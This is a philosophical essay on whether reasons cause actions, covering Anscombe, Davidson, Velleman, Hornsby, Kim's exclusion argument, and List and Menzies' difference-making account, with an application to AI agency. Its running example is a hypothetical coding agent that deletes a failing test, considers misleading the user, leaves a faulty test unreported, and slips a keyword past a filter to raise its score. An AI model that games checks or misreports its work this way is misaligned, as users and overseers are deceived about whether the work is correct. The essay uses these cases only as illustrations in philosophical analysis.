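G. E. M. Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason for acting. Some answers to "Why did you do that?" give something other than a reason. A man who knocked a cup off a table may say that he saw something and it made him jump. As Glock explains, Anscombe calls this a *mental cause*, because it is what produced the movement. But a man who takes revenge and says "He killed my brother" gives the ground of his action. People can also answer by redescribing what they are doing, as when someone climbing out of a window says "I'm making a quick exit."

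Anscombe may be less opposed to causes than her reputation suggests, since Glock finds a passage in which she seems to include intentional actions among the effects of mental causes. But many of those she influenced concluded that reasons explain actions without causing them. They then have to say what distinguishes a reason someone acted on from one she merely had. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru gives the example of Amelie, who has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol.

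Following Anscombe, we might ask Amelie why she is going. She doesn't have to observe herself to know, and we would normally accept a sincere answer. However, people sometimes get their own reasons wrong, and then something other than the answer must make it wrong. Glock mentions another approach, on which someone's reason is the one that fits the pattern of her thoughts, words and deeds. If Amelie has written to Carol and has not told Steve that she is coming, the pattern suggests that Carol is her reason for going. But Davidson could accept all of this as good evidence about what caused her to go.

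In a related proposal, Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro say that the reason for an action is whichever reason makes the most sense of it. Capraru objects that this makes people out to be more rational than they are. When someone puts off her work again, the reason that makes the most sense of her delay may be a better reason than the one she acted on.

Scott Sehon gives a *teleological* account, which explains an action by its purpose. Amelie travels in order to meet Carol, not Steve, and Sehon thinks that no causal relation can define this difference. He accepts that all goal-directed behaviour has a causal story, but says that these stories have no natural properties in common from the standpoint of physical science. Capraru replies that cognitive science might still find something they share, just as biologists can describe natural selection in general terms that physics does not provide.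 Carl Ginet appeals to an intention that accompanies the action. Amelie intends to meet Carol by travelling to Chicago, and this makes meeting Carol her reason whether or not the intention causes the trip.

Capraru defends the causal theory, but he thinks that such accounts have plausibly answered Davidson. Each identifies something true of Amelie's reason to meet Carol but not of her reason to meet Steve. His view seems too generous to Ginet. Suppose Amelie intends to meet Carol by travelling, but the intention has no influence on her, and she boards the train because of a wish to see Steve that she won't admit to herself. On Ginet's account, meeting Carol would still be her reason, which looks wrong.

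Sehon can avoid this mistake by saying that the trip was really directed at seeing Steve. But he treats "in order to" as basic, so he doesn't explain what makes an action directed at one goal rather than another. Davidson also left "in the right way" unexplained, so neither has a complete account.

Megan Fritts defends an account that fills the gap by asking what would have happened otherwise. On an account of this kind, Amelie goes because of Carol if she would have stayed at home had she not been meeting Carol. Capraru's counterexample is a shopper who goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados. He is also running out of yogurt but doesn't think of it. If the shop had cancelled the discount, he would have checked his list, noticed the yogurt and gone anyway. His trip therefore doesn't depend on the discounted avocados, although they were his only reason for going.

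A similar problem could arise in testing a coding agent. Suppose researchers remove one possible reason for deleting a test, and the agent still deletes the test. The agent may never have acted on that reason, or it may have acted on it before and then switched to another.

Capraru also raises a new challenge for those who deny that reasons cause actions. People often do what they have reason to do, and we can predict their actions from their reasons. This looks like a remarkable coincidence unless reasons tend to cause actions. Someone might reply that intentions cause our actions, and that we form our intentions in light of our reasons. But if that means our reasons cause our intentions, then reasons still cause actions, by way of intentions.

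Capraru admits that reasons and actions might have a common cause that science has yet to discover, so his argument mainly shifts the burden of proof. It is a strong argument against the view that reasons play no causal part in action. But it doesn't refute the more modest view, which Capraru leaves open, that causation is not part of what people mean when they say "because she wanted to see Carol".

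### The agent who disappears

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), J. David Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to clear up a small disagreement. The man grows angry, says hurtful things, and the friendship ends. He later realises that he had wanted to end it and that this desire made him say those things. A desire and a belief caused his words, but he may feel that his resentment was speaking rather than he himself. Someone who takes heroin while wishing she could resist it may feel much the same.

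Velleman thinks the desire-belief account fits these cases because something about them is defective. He argues that the agent takes part in a full-blooded action, and that a story in which mental states cause a movement leaves the agent out. He calls this the problem of "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind".

Velleman looks for a mental state that does the agent's job, rather than adding the agent as a further cause alongside mental states and events. That job is to review competing motives and support the one that provides the better reason. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If someone steps back from this desire and asks whether there is a good reason to follow it, she is already being moved by it. A desire about which desires to act on can't do the agent's job, because a person can disown it just as she can disown other desires.

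The invented numbers for the deleted test illustrate this repair. Before it thought about misleading the user, the coding agent had a net motivation of 7.2 to delete the test and 5 to fix the program. Suppose it also judges that the better reasons favour fixing the program, and has a desire of strength 3 to do what the better reasons favour. If fixing the program is certain to satisfy that desire, the motivation to fix it rises to 8, and the agent fixes the program. But the repair only adds another desire to the calculation. If the agent was missing from the competition among its other desires, it's hard to see how adding one more desire could include the agent.

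In *Agency and Alienation* (2004), Jennifer Hornsby rejects repairs of this kind. She says that a state playing the role of an agent "brings too little too late". It is too little because whole human beings are agents, and too late because they are already involved in what leads up to their actions. She also finds it odd to think that the desire-belief account works for people who are depressed or lack self-control, but fails for everyone else. We understand such people as having lost, or failing to exercise, human capacities, so we already think of them as agents. Ordinary actions don't need a special ingredient either. Someone who leaves the office and buys a newspaper on her way to the bus may hardly deliberate, but her agency is not defective.

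In *Agency and Actions*, Hornsby (2004) also argues against any account on which agency consists in some events causing others. One of her arguments is about omissions. A woman decides that she shouldn't have a chocolate and doesn't reach for the box. Someone else doesn't want to be disturbed and lets the telephone ring. Both do something intentionally and for a reason, but neither makes a movement that a desire and a belief could have caused.

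Hornsby argues that we explain omissions in the same way as other actions, so they don't need a separate theory. Suppose a woman spoils a show to take revenge on the producer. She might have put a sleeping tablet in the star's drink, or she might not have turned up. "She wanted revenge" explains what she did in either case. Hornsby concludes that such an explanation is about the woman and why she did what she did, not about why an event occurred. Unlike Sehon, Hornsby accepts that the explanation is causal, but she denies that it describes one thing inside a person causing another.

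Hornsby's other argument starts from David Hume, who noted that the will acts first on nerves and muscles and concluded that we have no power to move our limbs. She thinks he reached this absurd conclusion because he looked for agency in a chain of inner events, which includes no one who could move an arm. On her view, agents cause the results of their actions. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, but she does not cause her own braking. When we ask why the driver braked, we already assume that she is someone who can brake and has done so.

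According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele replies to Velleman that no desire could be the agent, because desires don't deliberate and decide as agents do. The agent is the human being who acts and who has the desires and beliefs. The man who insulted his friend did take part in his action, though defectively. A theory of intentional action can explain this without also being a theory of self-control or wholeheartedness.

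This is a convincing answer to Velleman, and Hornsby agrees that some of the problems he raises go away once we acknowledge that the agent is a human being. But Mele keeps the desire-belief account, which Hornsby thinks leaves that human being out.

Her argument from Hume doesn't establish this. We can explain how an engine turns a car's wheels without mentioning the car, and the car still moves. Similarly, the events in our nerves may be part of how we exercise our power to move our limbs, in which case Hume had no need to deny that we have this power.

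Omissions are harder for the causal theorist to explain. He could say that the woman's decision kept her from reaching for the chocolate, but that would explain the fact that she didn't reach for it, not an event. Davidson's theory therefore needs to be amended, but this is far from showing that the theory isn't about agency at all. Similarly, a coding agent that detects a faulty test and doesn't report it may have a reason for not reporting it, although nothing in its log corresponds to the omission.

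### Whether acting for a reason requires deliberation

Christine Korsgaard makes reflective endorsement central to agency. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and on Korsgaard's view the desire gives the person a reason only if it survives this scrutiny. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 against a conclusion one might draw from this view, that nobody acts for a reason without deliberating first. Deliberating is itself something we do for reasons, they argued, so acting for a reason cannot always require prior deliberation.

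The argument is a regress, which we can set out for a programmer who deletes a test:

1. Suppose that nobody does anything for a reason without first deliberating about whether to do it.
2. The programmer deletes the test for a reason, so she must first have deliberated about whether to delete it.
3. Deliberating is also something she did for a reason, perhaps because she could not undo the deletion.
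4. By the first step, she must already have deliberated about whether to deliberate.
5. If she did that for a reason as well, she needed a still earlier round of deliberation, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations before acting, but people do act for reasons. The supposition in the first step is therefore false.

The weak point is the assumption that people always deliberate for a reason. Sometimes a doubt simply occurs to someone and she starts to think it over. If the programmer started deliberating this way, she did not do so for a reason, and the series ends after one round.

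However, the argument doesn't need an endless series, because the supposition is false if anyone ever deliberates for a reason without first deliberating about whether to do so. People often stop to think because a decision is important, and they seldom debate beforehand whether to stop and think.

The argument also treats deliberation as one of the agent's actions, but in the broad sense of the word, deliberation may go on in an agent without being something the agent does. The competition between motivational forces in Sinhababu's theory might be an example. The agent would not perform this weighing for a reason, so the weighing could come before every action done for a reason without starting the regress.

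Korsgaard's view can also avoid the regress if it requires only that the agent be *able* to reflect on her desires, or that she endorse them in acting on them. Hieronymi's account similarly avoids it because she allows that an agent can face a question implicitly, and the agent could settle that question without thinking beforehand.

The regress does count against one answer to Davidson that Glock lists, which says that the reason someone acted on is the one she weighed in her deliberations. If she did not deliberate, this answer implies that she acted on no reason. The answer also allows for deliberation after the action, but it would be strange if someone could settle today which reason she acted on yesterday.

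The regress does not show that deliberation has no effect when it does take place. The programmer who stops to think may notice that the test is still useful and leave it alone.

### What the criticisms would require of an agent

If reasons are considerations, an agent that acts for reasons must be able to represent considerations and act on them. If a coding agent has the objective of having no failing tests, and its world model predicts that deleting a failing test will achieve this, it already has one consideration available, namely that deleting the test will clear the failure. To delete the test because it is *obsolete*, the agent must also represent the test as obsolete. On Hieronymi's account, it must also take this to settle whether to delete the test, so it would not be enough for the representation to cause the deletion by accident.

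Sehon's account requires behaviour directed at a goal. If an agent is trying to delete a test in order to get a clean run, we would expect it to try something else when it finds the file locked. On Anscombe's view, the agent would also have to know why it is acting without observing itself. A language model can answer "Why did you delete the test?", but it could produce a plausible answer by reading its own transcript, as an outsider might. To meet Anscombe's condition, the answer would have to come from whatever led the model to delete the test.

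Velleman would require a desire to act in accordance with reasons, strong enough to make a difference when other motives conflict. Mele and Hornsby hold that the desires and beliefs must belong to someone who acts. In humans, that is the person, but in an AI agent it could be the trained network, the character it plays, or the network together with the program that runs its commands. Hornsby's account is about living beings that can move their own bodies, so it gives little guidance on which of these qualifies, if any. Some philosophers go further and claim that no machine can act for reasons.

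Because of the regress, we can't require an agent to deliberate before everything it does for a reason. A coding agent that deletes a test without writing any chain of thought might still have a reason for doing so. Korsgaard's view would require the agent to be able to step back from its objective and ask whether to act on it, however well its actions served that objective.

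## The objection that reasons do no causal work

Someone can accept Davidson's view of what a reason is and still doubt that reasons cause anything. When a woman raises her arm to hail a cab, earlier events in her brain produce nerve signals that make her muscles contract. When a coding agent deletes a test, a computer produces the command by multiplying and adding many numbers. A complete account of either process seems to leave no causal role for reasons.

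*Epiphenomenalism* extends this thought to mental states in general. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo quotes T. H. Huxley's claim that the feeling of willing an act is only a symbol of the brain state that causes it. Yablo compares this with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points at his town at dawn and thinks he is making the lights come on and the clocks strike. The clocks would strike anyway, because their cogwheels turn. If Huxley was right, the boy would be just as deluded in thinking that his decision to point moved his finger.

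Some people reach this view from general principles about causation, and others from experiments on when people decide and how they explain their choices. The two kinds of argument need different answers.

### Anomalous monism

Davidson's own theory of the mind invites the objection. In "Mental Events" (1970) he developed his earlier remarks about causes and laws into *anomalous monism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* sets out as three principles:

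1. Some mental events interact causally with physical events.
2. Events related as cause and effect fall under strict laws.
3. There are no strict laws by which we could predict and explain mental events.

A strict law has no exceptions. Psychology cannot have strict laws, because things outside psychology can always interfere. A man who intends to raise his hand may fail because a chunk of plaster falls on his head. The basic laws of physics can be strict, since nothing lies outside physics to interfere.

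The principles look inconsistent. If a decision makes an arm go up, a strict law must cover the two events, yet no strict law mentions decisions. Davidson answers that the decision is a physical event, and that the law covers it under its physical description. The theory is a monism because it has only one kind of event, and it is anomalous because no strict laws apply to events under their mental descriptions.

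Critics asked what difference it then makes that the event was a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* retells an example Ted Honderich gave in 1982. Some green French pears make a grocer's scale read one pound because of their weight, and their colour and origin are irrelevant. If causes always work through strict laws, and only physical properties appear in those laws, then being a decision seems as irrelevant to the arm's going up as being French is to the scale's reading.

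In "Thinking Causes" (1993), Davidson rejected the question of whether an event had its effect *as* a mental event. He argued that causation relates two events however we describe them, so the question makes no more sense than asking whether one thing weighs less than another *as* a member of some class.

Jaegwon Kim, Ernest Sosa and Brian McLaughlin thought that this didn't address the objection. They agreed that a mental event can cause a physical event if it is itself a physical event, but they wanted to know whether it does so because of its mental properties. McLaughlin added that Davidson's view of causation doesn't settle this, since two events could be cause and effect however we describe them, and still be so because of only some of their properties. Davidson's comparison with weight seems to support his critics here. One apple weighs less than another however we describe the two,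 but it does so because of its mass, not its colour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the critics may have misread Davidson. He rarely spoke of properties. He thought that "mental" and "physical" mark two ways of describing one world, so asking which of them caused an effect would be like asking whether the event's English or German description caused it. This reading makes his position consistent, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for reasons. A reason is supposed to *explain* an action, and whether a cause explains something can depend on how we describe it. Jack's stomping explains why Jill woke, but describing the same event as his walking does not. We still need to know why "because she wanted a cab" is a good explanation, and not just a true description of a cause that explains the action only when described in neurological terms.

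Davidson also held that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, which means that two events cannot differ mentally without differing physically. Mental properties would then vary systematically with physical ones, unlike the nationality of the pears. But this does not show that mental properties cause anything, since a shadow also varies systematically with the object that casts it and does not help to move the object.

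### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim turned the worry into an argument that does not rely on strict laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents it as four principles, each plausible alone, that seem unable to be true together:

1. *Mental causation.* Some events, including pieces of behaviour, have mental causes.
2. *Physical completeness.* Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
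3. *Irreducibility.* The mental causes of behaviour are distinct from its physical causes.
4. *Exclusion.* No event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is a genuine case of overdetermination.

Suppose Jennie eats a peach because she wants one. The second principle implies that some state of her brain was sufficient for her movements. The third implies that her wanting the peach is not identical to that brain state. The fourth implies that the want was not a further sufficient cause. Kim understands the fourth principle as ruling out partial causes too, so we cannot avoid the conclusion by saying that the want merely helped.

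The exception for overdetermination doesn't apply either. A house fire is overdetermined when someone drops a lit match just as lightning strikes, and each alone would have burned the house down. Those two causes are independent of each other, but Jennie's want depends on the state of her brain.

Each of the main replies gives up one principle. Epiphenomenalists give up the first and hold that reasons never have effects. If they are right, nobody believes epiphenomenalism because of the arguments for it. This is awkward because we think that a person knows a conclusion only if she believes it *because* of the premises. For example, a machine that prints syllogisms at random does not know that humans are mortal when it happens to print a valid argument for that conclusion.

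Dualists who think that a non-physical mind acts on the body reject the second principle. They have to explain why conservation laws seem to rule out outside influences, and why neuroscientists keep finding neural causes for behaviour. Reductionists reject the third principle and say that wanting a peach is the same thing as being in a certain brain state, so the want causes whatever the brain state causes. The standard objection is that very different physical states can realise the same mental state. For example, a shark and a human can both be hungry for fish, although their brains are in different states.

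The remaining option is to deny exclusion. One reason to do so is that the argument applies to anything that different physical states could realise, not just minds, and so includes the things that biologists and geologists study. If the argument were sound, programmers would also be wrong to say that a bug crashed a server, since the electrical state of the machine was sufficient for the crash. Some philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake. Kim answered that the problem is to explain *how* such things could be causes, and that pointing to more examples doesn't explain it.

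One explanation assigns the two causes different effects. A woman can hail a cab in many ways. Her exact brain state may explain exactly how her arm moved, while her wanting a cab explains why she hailed one at all. Similarly, a coding agent could delete a test file with any of several commands. The precise numbers in its activations may explain why it chose one command over another, while its representing the test as obsolete explains why it deleted the file at all. This explanation is promising, but it must still explain what makes the representation, and not the numbers, the cause of the deletion. Philosophers who understand causes as things that make a difference have tried to do this.

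### Causes that fit their effects

Yablo imagines a pigeon that pecks only at red things. It sees a crimson patch and pecks. Crimson is a shade of red, so the patch's being crimson was sufficient for the pecking. The exclusion principle would then imply that the patch's being red was irrelevant, which is clearly wrong. If anything, redness is the better candidate for the cause, since the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet patch too.

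The lesson Yablo draws is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, including enough to bring the effect about and nothing unnecessary. He makes this precise with the idea of screening off. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. A proportional cause must meet two conditions:

- None of its own parts screens it off.
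- It screens off anything of which it is a part.

In the sense of "part" used here, driving home is part of speeding home, because speeding home is driving home with something added. Yablo thinks that a pain is likewise part of the brain state that realises it on a given occasion. If a man in pain winces, and would still have winced had different neurons realised the same pain, then the pain screens off the exact brain state and is the more proportional cause of the wince.

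Yablo's reply depends on this account of how mental states relate to brain states, and not everyone accepts it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, keep the idea of proportionality but express it in terms of difference-making. A difference-making cause is a factor whose presence or absence goes with the presence or absence of the effect, other things held fixed. On their definition, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditionals are true:

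1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

We test each conditional against all relevantly similar situations, not only what actually happened. List and Menzies give the example of a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. A patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition for being the cause of her recovery, since a patient who took 100 mg would stay ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, since she would also have recovered on 200 mg. "At least 150 mg" meets both, since she would recover on any regular dose in that range and stay ill on any lower dose.

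### An intention that passes and a brain state that fails

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, applied this way of thinking to research on monkeys at Caltech. Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes a monkey's intention to reach for a particular target. Their program used average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5% accuracy compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so one intention can correspond to many different patterns of firing in individual neurons.

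Suppose a monkey intends to reach for the fruit and does so. On this occasion, firing pattern 1 realises the intention. List and Menzies ask whether the intention or the exact pattern caused the reach. Three situations show how the test works.

| Situation | Intention to reach for the fruit | Firing pattern 1 | Monkey reaches for the fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Present | Present | Yes |
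| Another pattern realises the same intention | Present | Absent | Yes |
| The monkey has no such intention | Absent | Absent | No |

The intention meets both conditions, because the monkey reaches whenever it has the intention and does not reach when it lacks it. Firing pattern 1 meets the first condition, because the monkey reaches whenever the pattern occurs, but fails the second, because in the middle row the monkey reaches without it. So the exact pattern was sufficient for the reach but was not its difference-making cause. List and Menzies conclude that exclusion can run *downwards*, with the intention excluding the exact brain state as a cause.

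This result depends on the facts about the monkey. If pattern 1 led to the reach but other forms of the same intention did not, the exact pattern, not the intention, would be the cause. Similarly, a pigeon that pecks only at crimson pecks because the patch is crimson, not because it is red. List and Menzies also prove that both levels can pass the test together. They both do when the intention takes the same form in all the most similar situations, and the action would not have occurred if the intention had taken a different form.

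On this view, whether a reason is a cause is therefore an empirical question, and the answer can vary between systems. Suppose a coding agent can represent a test as obsolete through many slightly different activation patterns. If the agent deletes the test under all of these patterns, but keeps it when it represents the test as current, then the representation of the test as obsolete causes the deletion. That representation is not the cause if, through some accident of training, only one of the patterns leads to deletion.

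### How much the test depends on its assumptions

The second condition concerns what would have happened without the exact firing pattern. List and Menzies assume that another pattern would have realised the same intention. If the intention would instead have disappeared with the pattern, the monkey would not have reached, and the exact pattern would have passed the test too.

List and Menzies defend the assumption by appealing to how people ordinarily judge causes. We expect a cause to go on producing its effect when the background changes a little. Shooting someone at point-blank range is a clear case, since the victim would have died under many slightly different circumstances. David Lewis contrasts this with a letter of recommendation he writes that gets one candidate a job. The losing candidate takes a job in a distant city, marries there and has descendants who eventually die. Those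 deaths would not have occurred without the letter, but we hesitate to say that the letter caused them, because many small changes would have broken the connection. They suggest that scientists who study minds similarly expect a mental cause to produce its effect however the brain realises it.

This is a fair description of how psychologists talk, but it makes the result depend partly on which variations we allow, and List and Menzies accept that this choice varies with context. Jäger's *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* raises two objections to their account, develops a rival theory from Yablo's earlier work, and questions whether the exclusion principle is false for difference-making causes.

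List and Menzies also set aside cases with a backup cause, but these cases matter a good deal when the cause is a reason. The discount on avocados was the only reason Capraru's shopper acted on, yet it fails the second condition because he would have gone anyway, for yogurt. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that a reason caused the action, but failing it is not good evidence that the reason had no effect.

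### Whether making a difference is enough

Kim would not accept that the monkey refutes his principle. He says the causation at issue is "generation, or effective production", which he takes to be a stronger relation than dependence. On this view, the intention may make a difference to whether the monkey reaches, but only the neurons produce the movement.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained what production is. Kim takes the idea from Anscombe, who treated it as basic. If production means only that the cause is enough for the effect in a wide range of circumstances, it is too weak to be causation. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is sure not to become pregnant, but the pill doesn't cause this. By contrast, scientists look for difference-making in randomised experiments, and we can use it to work out what to change if we want a different result.

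Kim's side can answer that dependence also needs an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that when "if she had not wanted a cab, she would not have raised her arm" is true, something in the world makes it true. It may be true only because the want depends on a brain state that causes her arm to rise. A well-known example is a soprano who sings the word "shatter" and breaks a glass. The pitch breaks the glass, and the meaning seems irrelevant. If God would have protected the glass had the word meant something else, the breaking also depends on the meaning, but the meaning still doesn't seem to be what broke the glass.

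The example shows that a factor can make a difference to an action without being the agent's reason for it. This holds even if, as one could reply, God's policy makes the meaning relevant, just as a password is relevant to opening a door. Suppose a filter lets a coding agent delete a test only if the agent's message includes the word "obsolete". An agent that wants a good score learns to include the word. Writing the word then affects whether the test is deleted, but the agent's reason for deleting the test is to get a good score.

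Kim's question about production therefore remains open, and it may have no good answer until someone says what production is. It matters less for explaining actions than it seems to. Davidson wanted to know what distinguishes the reason someone acted on from a reason she merely had. Both reasons are realised by neurons that produce some effect. We can't work out which reason she acted on from the claim that only neurons produce movements, but we often can by asking what she would have done without each reason.

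### Whether it matters what a state is about

A state that represents a test as obsolete might cause an agent to delete the test even if what the state is *about* made no difference. This would be a problem for the compromise that an agent's reason is what the state represents, while the state itself causes the action.

The worry arises because what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Yablo describes someone who wants water and reaches out a hand. His exact double on another planet, where a different liquid fills the rivers, wants that liquid instead and also reaches out a hand. Since they want different things but act the same way, their shared internal state seems to fully explain what they do, and what each of them wants seems irrelevant. Similarly, two copies of a coding agent could have identical activations while working on separate projects. One thinks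 that a test in the first project is obsolete, the other thinks this of a test in the second, and both issue the same command.

Yablo replies that the argument relies on too strict a standard. His proportionality principle compares a cause only with its own parts and with things that contain it. A want that we specify mainly by its object, and hardly at all by what goes on inside the person, does not have the shared internal state as a part, so the principle does not count against it. To rule out such wants as causes, the critic would have to require a cause to do better than every other candidate, however the two are related.

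Almost nothing would pass that requirement. Yablo works out the odds on the assumption that any candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. A candidate then has a one in four chance of surviving a comparison with one rival, since it must screen off the rival and must also not be screened off by it. With *n* candidates, the chance that all of them are eliminated is

(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

This comes to 56% for two candidates, 82% for three and 98% for five. The equal odds and the independence of the comparisons are arbitrary assumptions, but the calculation shows how easily the requirement could leave an effect with no cause.

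Mentioning what a thought is about can also improve an explanation. In an example Yablo borrows from W. V. Quine, a cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto that roof. Many different brain states would count as wanting this, and no anatomist could describe what they have in common without mentioning the roof. The want would therefore explain the jump better than any one of the brain states would. The same could be true of the many activation patterns in which an agent represents a test as obsolete, though researchers would have to find out whether those patterns share some simpler feature.

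### List on whether AI systems control their actions

Christian List has since applied the difference-making account to AI in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), where he proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an *intentional agent*, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have *alternative possibilities* to choose from. And it must have *causal control*, meaning that its intentional states are the difference-making causes of its actions. List defends using the same conditions for people and machines by pointing out that people also consist of parts that have no minds.

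In a draft of the paper, List (2024) explains causal control with the example of a committee vote. He raises his arm because he intends to vote "yes". He would not raise it without that intention, and with that intention he would also raise it in similar circumstances. A detailed brain state would be too specific to control the action in this way. List also uses the idea of a *control variable*, something we can change to produce systematic changes in something else. We usually influence people more effectively by giving them information and motives than by acting directly on their brains, which suggests that the control variables for human action are psychological.

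Whether an AI system has causal control then depends on where its control variables are. It has causal control if the best explanation of what it does sometimes cites its goals or what it represents, but not if the best explanation always cites low-level states, such as steps in the underlying algorithm. A deterministic algorithm would not rule out such control, just as the firing pattern being physically sufficient did not rule out the monkey's intention as a cause.

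List needs a way to avoid attributing free will to very simple devices. We can say that a thermostat "wants" a room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" that it is colder, and that a chess program evaluates the permitted moves and picks the one with the highest value. He answers that we can explain both just as well without goals or choices. For instance, we can treat the chess program as a rule that determines each board position from the previous one. List argues that we should describe a system as making choices only if this explains its behavior better than we otherwise could. He thinks that it does for people, and that it could for an AI system so complex that other explanations are infeasible in practice.

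Complexity alone does not seem enough to support List's conclusion. The weather is too complex to explain molecule by molecule, but meteorologists explain it better with fronts and pressure systems than with goals. Evidence that states with the role of goals and beliefs make the difference to what the system does would support the conclusion. But a high-level state can make that difference without being a reason, as Claude's "desperate" pattern does.

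List sets out criteria for free will without trying to settle whether any current AI system meets them. He contrasts his approach with that of Frank Martela, who argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have what he calls functional free will. The draft allows that language models may have no stable beliefs, because they can give inconsistent answers to different users and prompts. It cites Levinstein and Herrmann's view that whether they have beliefs is largely an empirical question. An accurate picture of the world could help a model predict text, so training might produce internal states that work as beliefs even though nobody designed them.

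*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* accepts List's three conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. It argues that strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of values, and that this ability requires consciousness and emotions that current AI systems lack. This objection concerns free will and does not challenge List's account of causal control. An agent could act because of what it represents without being free in this stronger sense.

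### What timing can show

The other source of doubt is experimental. Noema's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* recounts headlines announcing that free will is an illusion because your brain decides before you do. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky included this in a much larger argument in *Determined* (2023), which traced behaviour to hormones, childhood trauma and gut bacteria, all outside the person's control.

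Suppose a scientist asks a volunteer to press a button whenever she likes and to report when she decided to press it. Recordings show activity building up in her brain before the moment she reports. One might infer that the early activity caused the press and that her decision came too late to matter.

The inference fails if the early activity led to the press through the decision. An event can have one sufficient cause at an earlier time and another at a later time, as when one domino knocks over a second and the second knocks over a third. Kim's exclusion principle allows for this, since it applies only to causes that occur at the same time. Yablo makes a related point in discussing an argument of Bertrand Russell's, which is that if a cause became irrelevant whenever another event in the chain was enough for the effect, no cause could precede its effect. Sapolsky's wider argument has the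 same gap. A childhood trauma may influence what someone does by changing what she fears and believes, and in that case her fears and beliefs are part of how the trauma influences her actions.

To show that the decision had no effect on the press, the recordings would have to support something closer to Huxley's view, on which the early activity causes the press and separately causes the experience of deciding. The difference-making test asks whether the person's finger would still move if the early activity occurred and she then decided not to press. The fact that the activity was recorded earlier cannot answer this by itself. The reported time also doesn't settle when the decision occurred, because the person has to notice her decision and judge when it happened, and she could be wrong about both.

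Pressing a button at an arbitrary moment is also a poor example of acting for a reason. The participant has a reason to press the button at some point, because she agreed to take part, and she had that reason long before the recorded brain activity began. But she has no reason to press it now rather than two seconds later, so something other than a reason has to determine the timing. If we found that brain activity determines it, we could not infer from this what happens when someone chooses between two jobs.

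### What mistaken reports can show

The experiments in which people chose among identical items raise a different doubt. Their choices depended partly on the items' positions, but the reasons they gave were about quality.

Such mistakes are less of a problem for Davidson than for anyone who identifies a person's reason by asking her. If a reason is a cause, we should expect people to make mistakes about it, as they do about other causes.

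The results also come from a situation in which the items were the same, so people had no good reason to choose one over the others and something else must have determined their choice. If one item had had a hole in it, most people would presumably have left it on the table, and "because it has a hole" would have been the right explanation. We can test that explanation without relying on anyone's report, by mending the hole and seeing whether people start to choose the item.

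So a person can report a false reason for her choice and still have had a real reason that she failed to identify. She may have taken the item on the right because she wanted the best one and the last one she looked at seemed best to her. Her position in front of the table would then have influenced her belief, and her belief would have influenced her choice. To show that reasons had no effect on choices, an experimenter would have to change what people want and believe about their options and find that they still choose the same way.

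## Whether AI agents have goals and beliefs that can explain what they do

Before we can check whether a coding agent would still delete the test if it wanted or believed something different, we have to establish that it wants or believes anything. Engineers attribute a learned objective and a world model to it. These can serve as the desire and belief in Davidson's account only if they are states that could have caused the deletion, and philosophers disagree about what it takes for an agent to have such states.

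### Three standards for having a desire or a belief

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares several theories of belief and desire, which differ in how much they require of an agent's internal workings.

According to *interpretationism*, the least demanding view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Davidson and Daniel Dennett both held versions of this view. To avoid attributing beliefs to thermometers, Dennett adds that the attribution must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

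According to *dispositionalism*, what a system believes and desires also depends on what it would do in other circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. Each definition refers to the other state, so we have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so for him a system that behaved and reasoned like a believer but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline case of believing.

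According to *representationalism*, having a belief or goal requires an inner state with the right content and effects. Jerry Fodor's version has three conditions: the states can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied; they have causal powers; and our everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires are largely true of them.

| Standard | When a coding agent wants a clean run |
|---|---|
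| Interpretationism | Attributing this want explains its behaviour better than any description without wants |
| Dispositionalism | In a wide range of circumstances, it would do what it takes to be a way of getting a clean run |
| Representationalism | It has an inner state that represents a clean run as its goal, and this state helps to cause what it does |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are the characters of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character has a file containing its backstory, goals and observations. A language model reads the important parts of the file and writes a plan for the character's day. One character, whose file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents meet all three standards. Little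 besides the goal would connect the character's many conversations. The character is disposed to do what would make the party a success if its observations are accurate. Its file consists of English sentences, which have content and directly affect what it does.

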